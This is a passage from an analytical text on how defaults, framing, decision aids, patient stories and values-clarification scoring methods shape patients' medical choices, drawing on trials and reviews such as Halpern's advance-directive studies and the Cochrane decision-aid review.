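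Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life. They cite Slovic's work on preference construction and point out that people rarely make such decisions and seldom learn how they turned out. If the phone call had helped each patient find a preference that did not depend on the form, the groups should have become more alike, but they did not. The patients' endorsement of their answers, even once they knew everything, is therefore weak evidence that the answers were their own. The call also had a default, because keeping the signed form took no effort, whereas a valid new one needed two witnesses or a notary.

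Patients with opposite defaults gave different answers but were equally satisfied with them. A questioner therefore can't tell from a patient's satisfaction whether the form produced his preference.

### The larger trial

The same group repeated the experiment at 20 clinics in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh. Halpern, Small and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days*, analyzed 492 seriously ill patients, most with cancer, and followed them for a median of 18 months. Only 264 returned a valid directive. Among these, 63.5% chose comfort when it was pre-ticked, 49.5% when nothing was, and 37.5% when life extension was. Among all 492 patients, the shares were 33.9%, 28.5% and 22.0%. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* found a similar pattern among cancer patients in China, where comfort care was less popular: 32.6% chose it when it was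 the default, twice as many as on a comparable form with no default.

The American trial also tracked what happened to the patients, mainly by counting the days they spent alive and out of the hospital. The median was 554 days with the comfort default, 550 with the life-extension default and 486 with the standard form. By the trial's statistical test, neither default was meaningfully worse than the standard form. The groups also did not differ in quality of life, uncertainty about their decisions, place of death, hospital and intensive care admissions, or the cost of hospital care. In *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), Halpern says the researchers had expected the comfort default to have some benefits, such as better quality of life or lower costs.

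It is reassuring that a pre-ticked box did not shorten anyone's life, but it is less clear why the choices made so little difference. Part of the reason may be that choices on the two pre-ticked forms differed by only 12 percentage points when everyone is counted. A directive also matters only if the patient becomes unable to decide, and many may not have reached that point.

Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) suggest another reason: people trust defaulted answers less. They had 1,706 participants play patients or their spouses in an imaginary case. The patients completed a directive with or without comfort defaults, and the spouses learned whether the form had defaults. Everyone then imagined that the patient would die without treatment but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a grandchild. The defaults raised the odds of recording a wish for comfort care (odds ratio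 2.1), but also the odds that someone would later override the patient's recorded choices (odds ratio 1.3). Lower confidence in the choices accounted for only a small part of the increase in overrides. It is unknown whether real families and doctors do the same.

### Whether anyone can present a choice neutrally

A frame changes how the facts look, while a default changes what happens when a patient doesn't actively choose. A patient in Halpern's experiment who signed without reading closely had chosen a plan of care, whereas a person who did nothing in McNeil's had chosen nothing. A patient can undo a frame by working out the death rate from the survival rate, or the reverse, and seeing that both describe the same risk. A default has no second figure to work out. It makes one answer easier to give and perhaps hints at what the hospital recommends.

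Some people argue that neutral presentation is impossible, so a doctor might as well choose the frame and the default that do the most good. The premise is hard to dispute, because a doctor has to state a risk in some words. Tversky and Kahneman note that people would be consistent if they translated every description into one standard form, such as survival rates, but that people don't do this on their own. Even if they did, someone would have to pick the standard, and a hospital that always used survival rates would get consistent answers tilted toward surgery.

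Leaving the form blank doesn't remove the default either. If a patient leaves his goals blank and later becomes unable to make decisions, relatives and clinicians decide for him. The trial protocol, *Default options in advance directives*, describes a "prevailing societal default toward aggressive care" in that situation. Alex Smith writes on the medical blog GeriPal that without a form, the default is arguably to attempt resuscitation. Halpern and colleagues add that most patients in their first trial chose comfort even on the standard form, so the existing default may not serve most people well.

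The second half of the argument does not follow. Some influence may be unavoidable, but its size can change. Macchi and Zulato reduced a gap of 42 percentage points to 2 by rewording a few numbers, without deciding which treatment people ought to prefer. And a default that suits most patients can still attribute to the rest a preference they don't hold. A hospital may have good grounds for making comfort care its policy when nobody knows what a patient wants. It should then record this as its policy, because a pre-ticked box that the patient left unchanged is weak evidence of his wishes.

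Three common proposals for reducing the influence each help with part of the problem. One is balanced framing, which gives the patient both figures and which standards for patient decision aids also call for. It makes it harder to mislead him with one number, but someone still has to decide which figure comes first and which outcomes to include. In another study from the cancer review, people who saw a picture showing only survival were less likely to want chemotherapy added to hormone treatment than people who also saw deaths and their causes.

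Forced active choice removes the pre-ticked mark and requires an answer. The form then records only choices the patient has made, and this would have caught those who signed without paying attention. But the options still have an order, and nobody can force a sick person to finish the paperwork. Nearly half of the patients in the larger trial never returned a valid form, and their doctors would still have had to treat them in an emergency.

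Disclosure means telling people about the influence. McNeil and colleagues hoped that awareness of framing would reduce bias. Patients are entitled to know in any case, but Halpern's phone calls suggest that telling them afterwards changes little. Warning them earlier may not work either. In a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff, which Woodhead describes, people who had learned about *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how well one could have predicted a known answer, still showed it.

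A doctor can also use the two frames as a test. She can tell the patient how many people survive surgery, ask which way he leans, then tell him how many die and ask again. If he wants surgery both times, the wording probably didn't determine his answer. If he switches, she has learned that he needs to think about the risk of dying in surgery. His first answer may affect his second, though. The test works less well for defaults, since a patient who has already seen one answer marked can't easily forget it.

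Halpern and colleagues consider replacing forms with structured conversations about what matters to the patient, with the relatives who may have to decide for the patient present. They think this could be the best approach for patients with well-trained doctors and experienced families, but doubt that it would work for everyone. Conversations also have frames and defaults, which are harder to inspect than a pre-ticked box on a form.

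## Patient decision aids in 209 trials

A patient decision aid is the same for every reader, so it is easier to test than a conversation. By early 2022, researchers had run at least 209 randomized trials comparing people who used an aid with people who didn't.

### A decision aid, page by page

A good example is *Should I take a statin?* (2023), a 12-page aid for people who have never had heart disease or a stroke. Statins are daily tablets that lower cholesterol. The aid comes from NICE, the public body that writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England.

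The first page states the decision and lists seven questions that the aid answers, such as what taking a statin involves. The second page explains risk. A clinician uses the QRISK calculator to estimate the reader's chance of getting heart disease or having a stroke within ten years, and the reader can write the score on the page. To explain a score of 20%, NICE describes a crowd of 100 people with the same score, of whom 20 will fall ill and 80 will not. It then describes 100 possible futures for the reader, with the same split. Both explanations give the chance of staying well alongside the chance of falling ill, so the reader sees both frames.

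Page three lists other ways to lower the risk, such as stopping smoking, and tells readers that they could try these instead of a statin or alongside one. Page four gives the effect of the tablets. If 100 people with a score of 20% take a statin for ten years, about 80 stay well but would have done so anyway, about 7 stay well because of the statin, and about 13 fall ill despite it. Later pages repeat the diagram for other scores, including these:

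| QRISK score | Fall ill without a statin, out of 100 | Fall ill with a statin | Stay well because of the statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20% | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 40% | 40 | 25 | 15 |

The statin prevents between 35% and 40% of the cases in every row. But of 100 people with a score of 10%, 96 would take the tablets for ten years without avoiding heart disease or a stroke as a result. Someone who knew only the 35% to 40% reduction would think the tablets equally worthwhile for everyone.

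Pages five and six present side effects the same way. Of 100 people who take a statin, 28 get muscle pain, but 26 of them would have had it anyway. Five get type 2 diabetes, one of them because of the statin. NICE says it has no precise figures for constipation, headaches and some other complaints.

Page seven is about making the decision. NICE asks readers whether they feel sure about the best choice, know the benefits and risks, are clear about which ones matter most to them, and have enough support. The questions come from a short test of *decisional conflict*, which is uncertainty about a choice, including feeling uninformed or unclear about one's values.

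The aid has weaknesses too. NICE asks readers whether they are clear about what matters to them, but gives them no exercise for working it out. The heart disease figures cover ten years, while most of the diabetes studies lasted four or five years. A reader who compares the 7 people helped with the 1 who gets diabetes may therefore underestimate the harm.

### The international standards

Anyone can publish a decision aid, and patients have trouble telling which ones are reliable. Researchers, clinicians and others formed the IPDAS Collaboration in 2003 to write the International Patient Decision Aid Standards. For the first version, Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues put 83 proposed criteria to a vote and kept 74 (*Developing a quality criteria framework for patient decision aids*, 2006).

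Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, describe the first update since 2013. The 202 voters came from 26 countries and included patients, policy makers, researchers and clinicians who do research. The new version has seven qualifying criteria, which make something a decision aid at all, ten essential criteria, which are meant to prevent biased decisions, and 54 enhancing criteria, which are desirable. A proposed change needed 66% agreement in each of the four groups of voters, according to Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*. Their list shows how much weight each safeguard received:

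| Safeguard against bias | Level in version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Shows good and bad features of the options in a balanced way | Essential |
| Uses the best available evidence and cites it in full | Essential |
| States who paid for the aid's development | Essential |
| Lets readers compare benefits and harms side by side | Enhancing |
| Gives probabilities in both frames | Enhancing |
| Describes how uncertain the probabilities are | Enhancing (previously essential) |
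| Took no money from anyone who gains or loses by the choice | Enhancing |
| Undecided patients found the information balanced | Enhancing |
| Includes an explicit values clarification exercise | Enhancing |

An aid about statins could meet the essential criteria even if a company that sells statins paid for it, provided that the aid disclosed the payment and its content was balanced. An aid must also either ask patients which features matter most to them or describe what it is like to live with the consequences, so asking about values is optional.

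*Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, a review written for the collaboration, criticized earlier standards for explaining little about what "balanced" means or how to assess it. The new version adds "neutral, unbiased, non-directive, complete" as examples. A reviewer can check fairly easily whether an aid is non-directive, meaning that it gives no recommendation and leaves the choice to the person. Neutrality is harder to check, and the standards do not require developers to ask undecided patients for their opinion.

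Many aids fail to meet even the basic criteria. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* (2026) scored 51 aids on the seven essential criteria that apply to every topic, and 24 met all seven. The criterion for balance was met by 96%, but only 76% named their funder and 67% stated a policy on updates. *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* (2026) scored nine aids about clot-dissolving drugs against the previous standards, and only three met all six qualifying criteria. One of the nine, which deliberately put positive information first, failed three of the six. In another review, *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, fewer than a quarter of the aids disclosed whether their authors stood to gain or lose by the reader's choice.

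### Two careful aids for one knee

Two aids about knee osteoarthritis, in which the cartilage of the joint wears down, show how much aids can differ and still count as "balanced". *Knee Osteoarthritis* (2016) is by Healthwise, an American nonprofit, and *Osteoarthritis of the knee* (2022) is by IQWiG, the German institute that wrote the prostate cancer booklet. Both help patients choose between a knee replacement and treatments such as exercise and painkillers.

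| | Healthwise | IQWiG |
|---|---|---|
| Helped by surgery | about 80 in 100 | 70 to 90 in 100 |
| Still have symptoms after surgery | no figure | 15 to 20 in 100 |
| Helped by other treatments | no figure, but may work less well than surgery in severe cases | 50 to 80 in 100 |
| Effect of waiting | someone who waits too long and loses strength may recover less easily | about 70 in 100 can delay surgery by at least two years, which makes a second replacement less likely |

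Both organizations tell readers that the choice is personal, and neither recommends a treatment. Healthwise has readers rate five concerns from 0 to 10, including relieving pain, avoiding surgery and avoiding a long recovery. In one quiz question, it also asks which treatment is most likely to relieve pain, and the correct answer is surgery. Instead of ratings, IQWiG provides blank boxes for what readers like and dislike about each option, and it points out that people who start with other treatments can still have surgery later.

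Every statement in the table may be true, since waiting can have both effects. But the Healthwise aid gives patients a reason to hurry, and the IQWiG aid a reason to wait. Patients who read the Healthwise aid will probably lean somewhat more toward surgery than those who read IQWiG's, though only a trial could show whether they do.

### What the trials found

The Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), combines 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. The trials compared aids with usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of a guideline, a leaflet on another topic or nothing at all. These are the main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

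| Outcome | Effect of the aid | Trials (people) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.90 points higher (10.60 to 13.19) | 107 (25,492) | High |
| Accurate risk perception | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 (7,796) | High |
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 (9,377) | Moderate |
| Decisional conflict: feeling uninformed | 10.02 points lower (7.74 to 12.31) | 58 (12,104) | High |
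| Decisional conflict: unclear about values | 7.86 points lower (6.02 to 9.69) | 55 (11,880) | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 (4,348) | High |
| Regret | no clear difference: 1.23 points lower (3.05 lower to 0.59 higher) | 22 (3,707) | High |

Aids that patients read before the consultation did not clearly change its length. These consultations were about 3 minutes shorter on average, but the interval runs from 7.84 minutes shorter to 1.90 minutes longer (5 trials, 420 people). When clinicians and patients used the aid together, the consultation took 1.5 minutes longer (0.79 to 2.20; 8 trials, 2,702 people).

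The third row of the table, *values-choice congruence*, matters most here. It measures how well the option a person chooses fits the values they state. If 25 in 100 patients would make an informed, fitting choice under usual care, a ratio of 1.75 means about 44 would do so with an aid. The gain is large, but only a tenth of the trials reported this outcome, which is why Cochrane is only moderately confident in the result.

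The trials also measured whether choices matched patients' values in different ways. Many counted a choice as a success only if the patient both knew enough about the options and chose in line with their stated values. An aid can raise that score just by teaching facts. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, which examined 86 earlier trials, found 17 measurement instruments in use, so the pooled figure combines results that do not all mean the same thing.

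Poor reporting is the main risk of bias. In 161 of the 209 trials, the reviewers could not tell whether participants and staff knew who had received the aid. In 100, they could not tell whether the researchers had left out unfavorable results. They rated 34 trials as having a high risk of bias on at least one point. Patients usually know they have been given a decision aid, and those who have just used one may say they feel informed partly because they think they should. Knowledge scores are less open to this problem because the questions have right answers.

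There is no right answer for checking a patient's sense of being clear about their values, and a persuasive leaflet could produce that feeling as well as a fair one could. The result for regret is also less reassuring than it looks, because patients in Halpern's experiment were equally satisfied even though opposite defaults had led them to different answers.

Averages over 71 decisions hide a lot of variation. *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids* found that computer-based aids significantly improved knowledge in 14 of 18 trials and reduced decisional conflict in 13 of 21. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*, searched for trials with cancer patients up to November 2025 because earlier results differed between brochures, telephone calls and websites. Aids may also need adapting for each country. *Effect of a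 patient decision aid on shared decision making* (2026), a randomized trial, used Dutch online aids for thyroid cancer, and their developers warn against using them unchanged in other countries, where guidelines and patients' needs differ.

### When an aid changes what people choose

Some aids change how many people have an operation or a test. Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, the previous version of the Cochrane review, pooled the effects on choices:

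- People were 0.86 times as likely to choose major elective surgery (0.75 to 1.00; 18 trials). The drop became statistically significant only when the reviewers removed a trial about preventive breast removal.
- Men were 0.88 times as likely to choose PSA screening, a blood test for prostate cancer (0.80 to 0.98; 10 trials).
- People with diabetes were 1.65 times as likely to start a new medication (1.06 to 2.56; 4 trials).

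For most other tests and screening decisions, the aids made no difference. The result for surgery is uncertain, because other pooled trials of elective surgery found almost no overall change in the share of people who chose an invasive treatment (risk ratio 0.97, 0.90 to 1.04).

The drop in PSA screening is the clearest case. If 50 in 100 men would have taken the test after usual care, about 44 would take it after using an aid. One explanation is that the aids corrected a mistaken belief that finding a cancer early can only help. Screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death, which is called *overdiagnosis*, and treating these cancers can only do harm. According to *Is overdiagnosis emphasised in cancer screening decision aids?*, from the Australian research center PCHSS, 20% to 50% of the prostate cancers that screening finds are overdiagnosed. A man who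 held the mistaken belief has good reason to reconsider the test when he learns this. The essential IPDAS criteria require screening aids to explain overdiagnosis. If this explanation is right, uptake was higher after usual care because men didn't know about overdiagnosis, and a good aid ought to lower it.

The other explanation is that the aids steer. Whoever writes a screening aid decides how prominently to describe overdiagnosis, and whether to put it before or after the deaths that screening prevents. Higher knowledge scores do not rule out steering, because a test based on the aid's contents measures whether readers learned what its writers chose to include. Supporters of the first explanation can point out that aids increased the use of diabetes drugs, so their writers aren't simply hostile to treatment. But different teams write aids on different topics, and each team may have its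 own leaning.

Comparing a decision aid with usual care can't establish whether the aid steers patients, because usual care isn't neutral. If a surgeon who likes to operate steered the comparison group toward surgery, the aid would lower the uptake of surgery by removing that influence. A fall in uptake therefore shows that the aid and usual care lead to different choices, but not which is closer to what patients would choose after a fair discussion.

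Researchers could better tell whether an aid corrects mistakes or steers people by recording what they believe and value before they see it. If the aid works by correcting mistakes, most of the change should come from men who held the mistaken belief. Men who already knew about overdiagnosis and still wanted the test should mostly still want it. The aid should also lead men who dread unnecessary treatment to drop the test, while men who want to find any cancer as early as possible keep it, and a few might take it up. An aid that steers would tend to push both groups the same way. The pooled results cannot show this, because a net loss of six men could mean that six dropped the test, or that sixteen dropped it and ten others took it up.

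The most direct evidence would come from comparing aids with each other. Suppose surgeons write one knee aid and physiotherapists write another, both meet the standards, and researchers randomly assign each patient one of them. If the same share of patients in each group chooses surgery, the writers' leanings probably had little effect. If the shares differ, the aids produced some of the patients' preferences. The Cochrane reviews don't provide this evidence, because the 2017 update removed 28 trials that compared detailed aids with simple ones, and the 2024 review included only comparisons with usual care.

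Correction probably explains much of the drop in PSA screening, because overdiagnosis is common and clearly relevant, and aids make people's estimates of risk more accurate. The evidence is weaker for surgery, and the two knee aids suggest that a careful author could move the result in either direction.

### Patient stories

Many aids include stories from people who have faced the same decision. A man can learn from figures that 15 in 100 men need incontinence pads after surgery, but not what it is like to wear them to work. In *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template*, which describes the design of a template for people with a genetic risk of cancer, future users said that stories were reassuring and engaging.

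Stories also affect choices in ways that facts alone do not. *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?* reviewed 13 studies comparing aids with and without a patient's story, and the story affected people's judgments or decisions in every study. When both versions contained similar information, people learned equally well from them, so extra facts are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some of the effect may be legitimate, since a story can help a person imagine an outcome and discover how much they would mind it.

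*The Effect of Patient Narratives on Information Search* gives several reasons to expect stories to have a strong effect: readers become absorbed in them, think about them at greater length, and rely on individual cases more than on statistics. It also notes that researchers still disagree about how stories affect health decisions. In an experiment by Shaffer and colleagues (2014), 200 women watched a video about surgery for early breast cancer, with or without stories from 12 survivors. According to *The Implementation of Shared Decision-Making Using Patient Decision Aid Tools* (2025), the stories affected the women's reasons for their imagined choices and how trustworthy and emotional they found the video.

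*Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives*, a review, reports that patient stories can override people's judgments of risk even when statistics beside them show how common each outcome is. It also cites a study by Khangura and colleagues suggesting that the patients in decision aids are more often satisfied with how their treatment turned out. An aid with balanced statistics could therefore still favor treatment through the patients it features.

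Choosing a fair set of stories is hard. An editor with room for two stories about knee surgery might try to balance them by picking one patient who is delighted and one who had a serious complication. This pair would overstate the risk, because by Healthwise's figures only 3 or 4 in 100 people have such a complication. Matching the true proportions would take at least 25 stories, and readers would probably still remember the frightening one.

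The voters on the first IPDAS standards kept only two of five proposed criteria about stories, a much smaller share than for most other topics. As a compromise, the designers of the cancer template made stories optional and had them describe how people reached a decision rather than how the treatment turned out. Such a story can suggest questions to ask without making one outcome seem more likely. But the designers also added pictures of the storytellers, and they worry that readers will follow the storyteller who seems most like them.

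## Values clarification exercises

A patient who has read the statistics and other patients' stories still has to work out what matters to her. Values clarification exercises are meant to help her do this, and some also calculate which treatment best fits her answers. The designer chooses the items, the answer format and the calculation method, and any of these can affect the result.

### What the user does

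Suppose a woman with knee osteoarthritis is choosing between a knee replacement and exercise therapy. The table shows what she would do in nine types of values clarification exercise, adapted from the longer list in Witteman and colleagues' 2021 review.

| Exercise | What she does |
|---|---|
| Pros and cons | Lists the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment, or marks the ones on a printed list that matter to her |
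| Rating | Gives each concern, such as pain relief, a number from 0 to 10 |
| Ranking | Puts the concerns in order of importance |
| Best–worst scaling | Sees a few concerns at a time and picks the most and least important of each set |
| Discrete choice | Chooses again and again between imaginary treatments that differ in pain relief, risk and recovery time |
| Adaptive conjoint analysis | Says how strongly she prefers one imaginary treatment to another, while software picks each new pair based on her earlier answers |
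| Time trade-off | Says how many years of life she would give up to avoid living with her bad knee |
| Open discussion | Talks about what matters to her with another person, who may have a list of topics |
| Multicriteria decision analysis | Says how much each concern matters, then sees a calculation of how well each treatment fits |

*Design Features of Explicit Values Clarification Methods* (2016) catalogued 98 exercises, of which the most common type was pros and cons. This type is easy to do, but a plain list doesn't show how much each item matters. Most of the exercises also gave users no way to add their own concerns, so if the woman cares most about being able to kneel in her garden, she may have nowhere to say so.

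Ratings show how much each item matters, but a patient can give every item a 10. Howard, Bansback and colleagues (2017), in *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, asked 810 patients at Canadian family practices to rate what would matter to them near the end of life. The median rating was 10 out of 10 for being comfortable, for having more time with family and for not having their death prolonged. People who wanted to live as long as possible cared very slightly more about comfort (a correlation of 0.08), though the researchers had expected them to care less. The ratings were also almost unrelated to the treatments people wanted. Howard and colleagues suspect that patients hadn't noticed they might have to give up one thing to get another. Patients can want both a long life and a comfortable one without contradicting themselves, and the researchers hadn't asked them which they would give up.

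Ranking forces a person to put their values in order, but it doesn't show how much more one matters than another. If the woman puts pain relief first and low risk second, she may care about pain relief three times as much or only a little more. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) add in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* that people rank the top and bottom of a long list fairly reliably, but not the middle.

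Best–worst scaling avoids the long list by showing a few items at a time. *Advancing Knowledge of Values-Clarification Processes During Complex Decision-Making Among Older Adults* (Cole, Deal and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for people with advanced cancer that has seven questions and takes up to eight minutes. The patient then gets a summary of her main concerns, with questions to ask her doctor about each one. The summary doesn't name a treatment, so she still has to find out how each option would affect her concerns.

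Discrete choice and conjoint analysis infer the woman's values from her choices between whole treatments, rather than from direct questions about how important pain relief is to her. If she keeps accepting a longer recovery in return for a little less pain, the software infers that pain relief matters more to her than a quick recovery. The adaptive version selects pairs that she should find almost equally good, because an easy choice reveals little about her values.

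A time trade-off produces a single number. Suppose the woman expects to live another 20 years and would give up two of them to have a healthy knee. A year with her bad knee is then worth 18/20, or 0.9, of a healthy year to her. The number measures how bad the knee is to her, but she still has to weigh the risks of the operation.

In an open discussion, a patient can raise concerns that no designer thought of, but the other person can also influence her more. Two trials in Witteman and colleagues' review show that a conversation can change people's choices or how they weigh benefits and risks. Kennedy and colleagues (2002) studied 894 women with heavy menstrual bleeding. An interview about their preferences reduced the use of a more invasive treatment, while information alone did not affect their choices. Lerman and colleagues (1997) studied 700 women with a family history of breast or ovarian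 cancer who were considering a genetic test. A discussion led them to put more weight on the test's limitations and risks and less on its benefits, but it did not reduce the number who intended to take it. Neither trial shows whether the interviewers steered the women.

### Adding up a score

Multicriteria decision analysis goes furthest, because it calculates an answer. In the simplest version, the software turns the woman's ratings into weights that add up to 1. A designer has already scored each treatment on each concern from 0 (very poor) to 1 (excellent), ideally using good clinical evidence. To calculate how well a treatment fits, the software multiplies its score on each concern by that concern's weight and adds up the results.

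In a made-up example, a woman rates pain relief 10, low risk 6 and quick recovery 4. Dividing each rating by the total of 20 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Concern | Rating | Weight | Surgery's score | Exercise therapy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Low risk | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Quick recovery | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

- Surgery: (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.58
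- Exercise therapy: (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.63

Therapy scores higher, even though surgery is much better at relieving pain, which matters most to her. This is because her other two concerns together count as much as pain relief, and therapy does well on both. She might not have seen this by looking at the table. The result is close, and surgery would score higher if pain relief had a weight above about 0.55 and the other two kept their proportions.

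*Exploring Values Clarification and Health-Literate Design in Patient Decision Aids* (Ayre, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a values clarification tool for Australians considering surgery for sciatica (leg pain from a pinched nerve). The user moves a series of sliders. One end of the pain slider is for pain that is not manageable, which counts toward surgery, and the other is for manageable pain, which counts toward trying other options first. A bar graph shows the strongest answers at the top. If the answers favor one option, that option appears in darker text. The user then states a choice, and the tool shows whether it fits the answers.

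This tool has two safeguards that many others lack. Users can reword the sliders and add reasons of their own, and they can see which option each answer favors. The second safeguard also lets someone who has already decided on surgery set the sliders to match. But the 20 patients who tried the tool in interviews liked it, and one said that it made him ask himself, "Was I being honest?"

### When a concern appears twice

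Now suppose another designer splits "pain relief" into two items, "less pain when walking" and "less pain at night". The woman cares a great deal about both, so she rates each 10. Each treatment scores the same on both items as it did on pain relief. The ratings now add up to 30, so each pain item gets a weight of about 0.33, low risk gets 0.2 and quick recovery gets about 0.13.

- Surgery: (2/3 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.13 × 0.2) = 0.69
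- Exercise therapy: (2/3 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.13 × 0.8) = 0.55

Surgery now scores much higher, although neither the woman nor the treatments have changed. She could have cancelled the effect by rating each pain item 5, but she was asked how important each one was, and her honest answer was 10. If a designer instead split "low risk" into infections and blood clots, and she rated both 6, therapy's lead would grow to 0.69 against 0.52. Both lists look reasonable, and neither designer has told her anything false.

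Real people respond to split lists in much this way. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weigh three objectives, which were spelled out as three, four, five or six items. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This happened with several ways of asking, though the effect was somewhat weaker when people judged whole options and the researchers worked out the weights from those judgments. Weber and colleagues think a detailed objective is easier to notice and bring to mind.

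*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers another explanation, which is that people may start by giving every item the same weight and then adjust too little. Pain relief would start at a third of the weight as one of the three knee concerns, but at half if it were split into two items, making four in all. The paper uses this idea to build a model that estimates the bias and corrects for it.

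Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected to how researchers had interpreted such experiments. Averages over large groups tend toward equal weights, which can look like a bias even if few individuals have it. This is a good reason not to assume that everyone overweights split items by the same amount. It matters less to a designer who wants to know whether more patients will choose surgery after using a new list, because that is a question about groups. They also show that weights based only on rank order easily become biased when the structure of the list changes, so asking for ranks instead of ratings doesn't solve the problem.

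The scale of the scores matters too. Suppose the designer gives the better treatment a 1 on each concern and the worse one a 0. With the original three ratings, surgery gets 0.5 for pain relief and nothing else, while therapy gets 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so they tie. In theory, the woman should have rated her concerns differently on this scale, because a weight should reflect how much the treatments differ. Pain relief matters a great deal to her in general, but it should hardly affect this choice if both treatments relieve pain about equally well. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* that people change their weights too little when the differences between outcomes grow or shrink.

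Asking directly about tradeoffs does not remove the problem either. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, had 336 people weigh the features of an apartment by saying how much of one feature would make up for a change in another. The weights depended on whether people compared the other features with the one they cared about most or the one they cared about least. Using both comparisons reduced the bias.

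The usual advice is to avoid overlapping items, but few designers report checking for overlap. In 2026, the health economics society ISPOR published *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, by van Til, Peay and colleagues. It reviewed exercises that measure preferences in numbers and found that only four of 50 studies mentioned overlap as a reason for removing an item. Overlap is also partly a matter of opinion. Pain at night and pain when walking are different problems, and a woman who sleeps badly may be glad to see them listed separately.

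A tool could instead run the calculation several times, with related concerns merged and then split. If therapy ranks first every time, the way the concerns were grouped did not decide the result. In the knee example the top-ranked treatment changes, so the tool should report that the treatments are close and that the choice depends on how much pain relief matters compared with everything else.

### What the trials found

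The review by Witteman and colleagues is the best summary of whether these exercises help. It covers 33 articles with trials of 43 exercises. Most of the trials compared a decision aid that included an exercise with an aid that only described the options or encouraged people to think about them. The pooled results favor the exercises, but the effects are small:

- Out of 100 people, about 4 fewer chose against their stated values (95% confidence interval 2 to 6; 11 trials).
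- Decisional conflict was 0.20 standard deviations lower (0.11 to 0.29; 14 trials). In the experiment by Yılmaz and colleagues, one standard deviation was about 14 points on a 100-point scale, so this would be a drop of about 3 points.

The trials agreed fairly well on how the exercises affected choices against stated values, but less well on decisional conflict. I², the share of the variation between trials that is due to real differences rather than chance, was low for choices against stated values (28%) and fairly high for decisional conflict (67%). Some exercises probably reduce conflict more than the average suggests, and others probably don't reduce it at all.

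Multicriteria decision analysis did better than the other types at getting people to choose in line with their values (P = 0.01). Witteman and colleagues suggest that designers consider it, but note that the result may be circular, because the software shows people which option fits their values and the researchers then count how many choose an option that fits. In the knee example, the woman who got the split list could follow the software's advice to have surgery, and a trial that used the same list to judge her choice would count it as matching her values.

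Many of the results on whether people's choices fit their values come from Witteman, Julien and colleagues (2020), *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?*, which reports six online experiments in which nearly 6,700 American adults imagined having colon cancer. In the largest experiment, people first said whether they would rather die or live with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that lets stool pass into a bag. They then chose between two treatments that were identical except that one carried a 4% chance of a colostomy and the other an additional 4% chance of death. Someone who preferred a colostomy to death but picked the treatment with the higher risk of death had chosen against their stated values.

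In that experiment, 22% of people did this without any exercise and 23% did so after a standard one. The most interactive exercise lowered the share to 14%. Across all six experiments, pros and cons and rating scales reduced decisional conflict but did not help people choose in line with their values, while strategies that calculated the best fit did. People can therefore feel surer of a choice without its fitting their values any better, so a drop in decisional conflict is not evidence that an exercise worked.

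The colostomy experiment is unusually clear because only one value is relevant and it favors one treatment. Most real decisions involve several values that favor different options, so researchers have to predict which option a person "should" choose, and the prediction depends on their method. The experiment by Yılmaz and colleagues shows the difficulty. They asked 282 Dutch people who had had other cancers to imagine having early lung cancer and choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiation. One group ranked six concerns. A second group compared 12 pairs of imaginary treatments, then saw which concerns had mattered most in their answers, but not which treatment fitted them. The third group did no exercise before choosing.

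The comparisons did not reduce decisional conflict or make people feel clearer about their values. People who made them were more likely to prefer the treatment that the researchers had predicted for them. But the researchers based these predictions on the software's estimates for people who made the comparisons and on rankings for everyone else. The software may have predicted preferences better than the rankings did, without helping people choose. The researchers also added this outcome after collecting the data.

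The comparisons also changed what people wanted. On a scale from 0 (surgery) to 10 (radiation), the average preference was 6.3 without an exercise, 6.1 after ranking and 5.0 after the comparisons. One sentence in the paper describes the shift as toward radiation, but these averages show a shift toward surgery. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that the comparisons drew attention to the main advantage of surgery, greater certainty that the cancer is gone. Everyone had received the same information, so the comparisons may have helped people notice an advantage they had overlooked. They may also have led people to give certainty more weight than they would have in a ranking.

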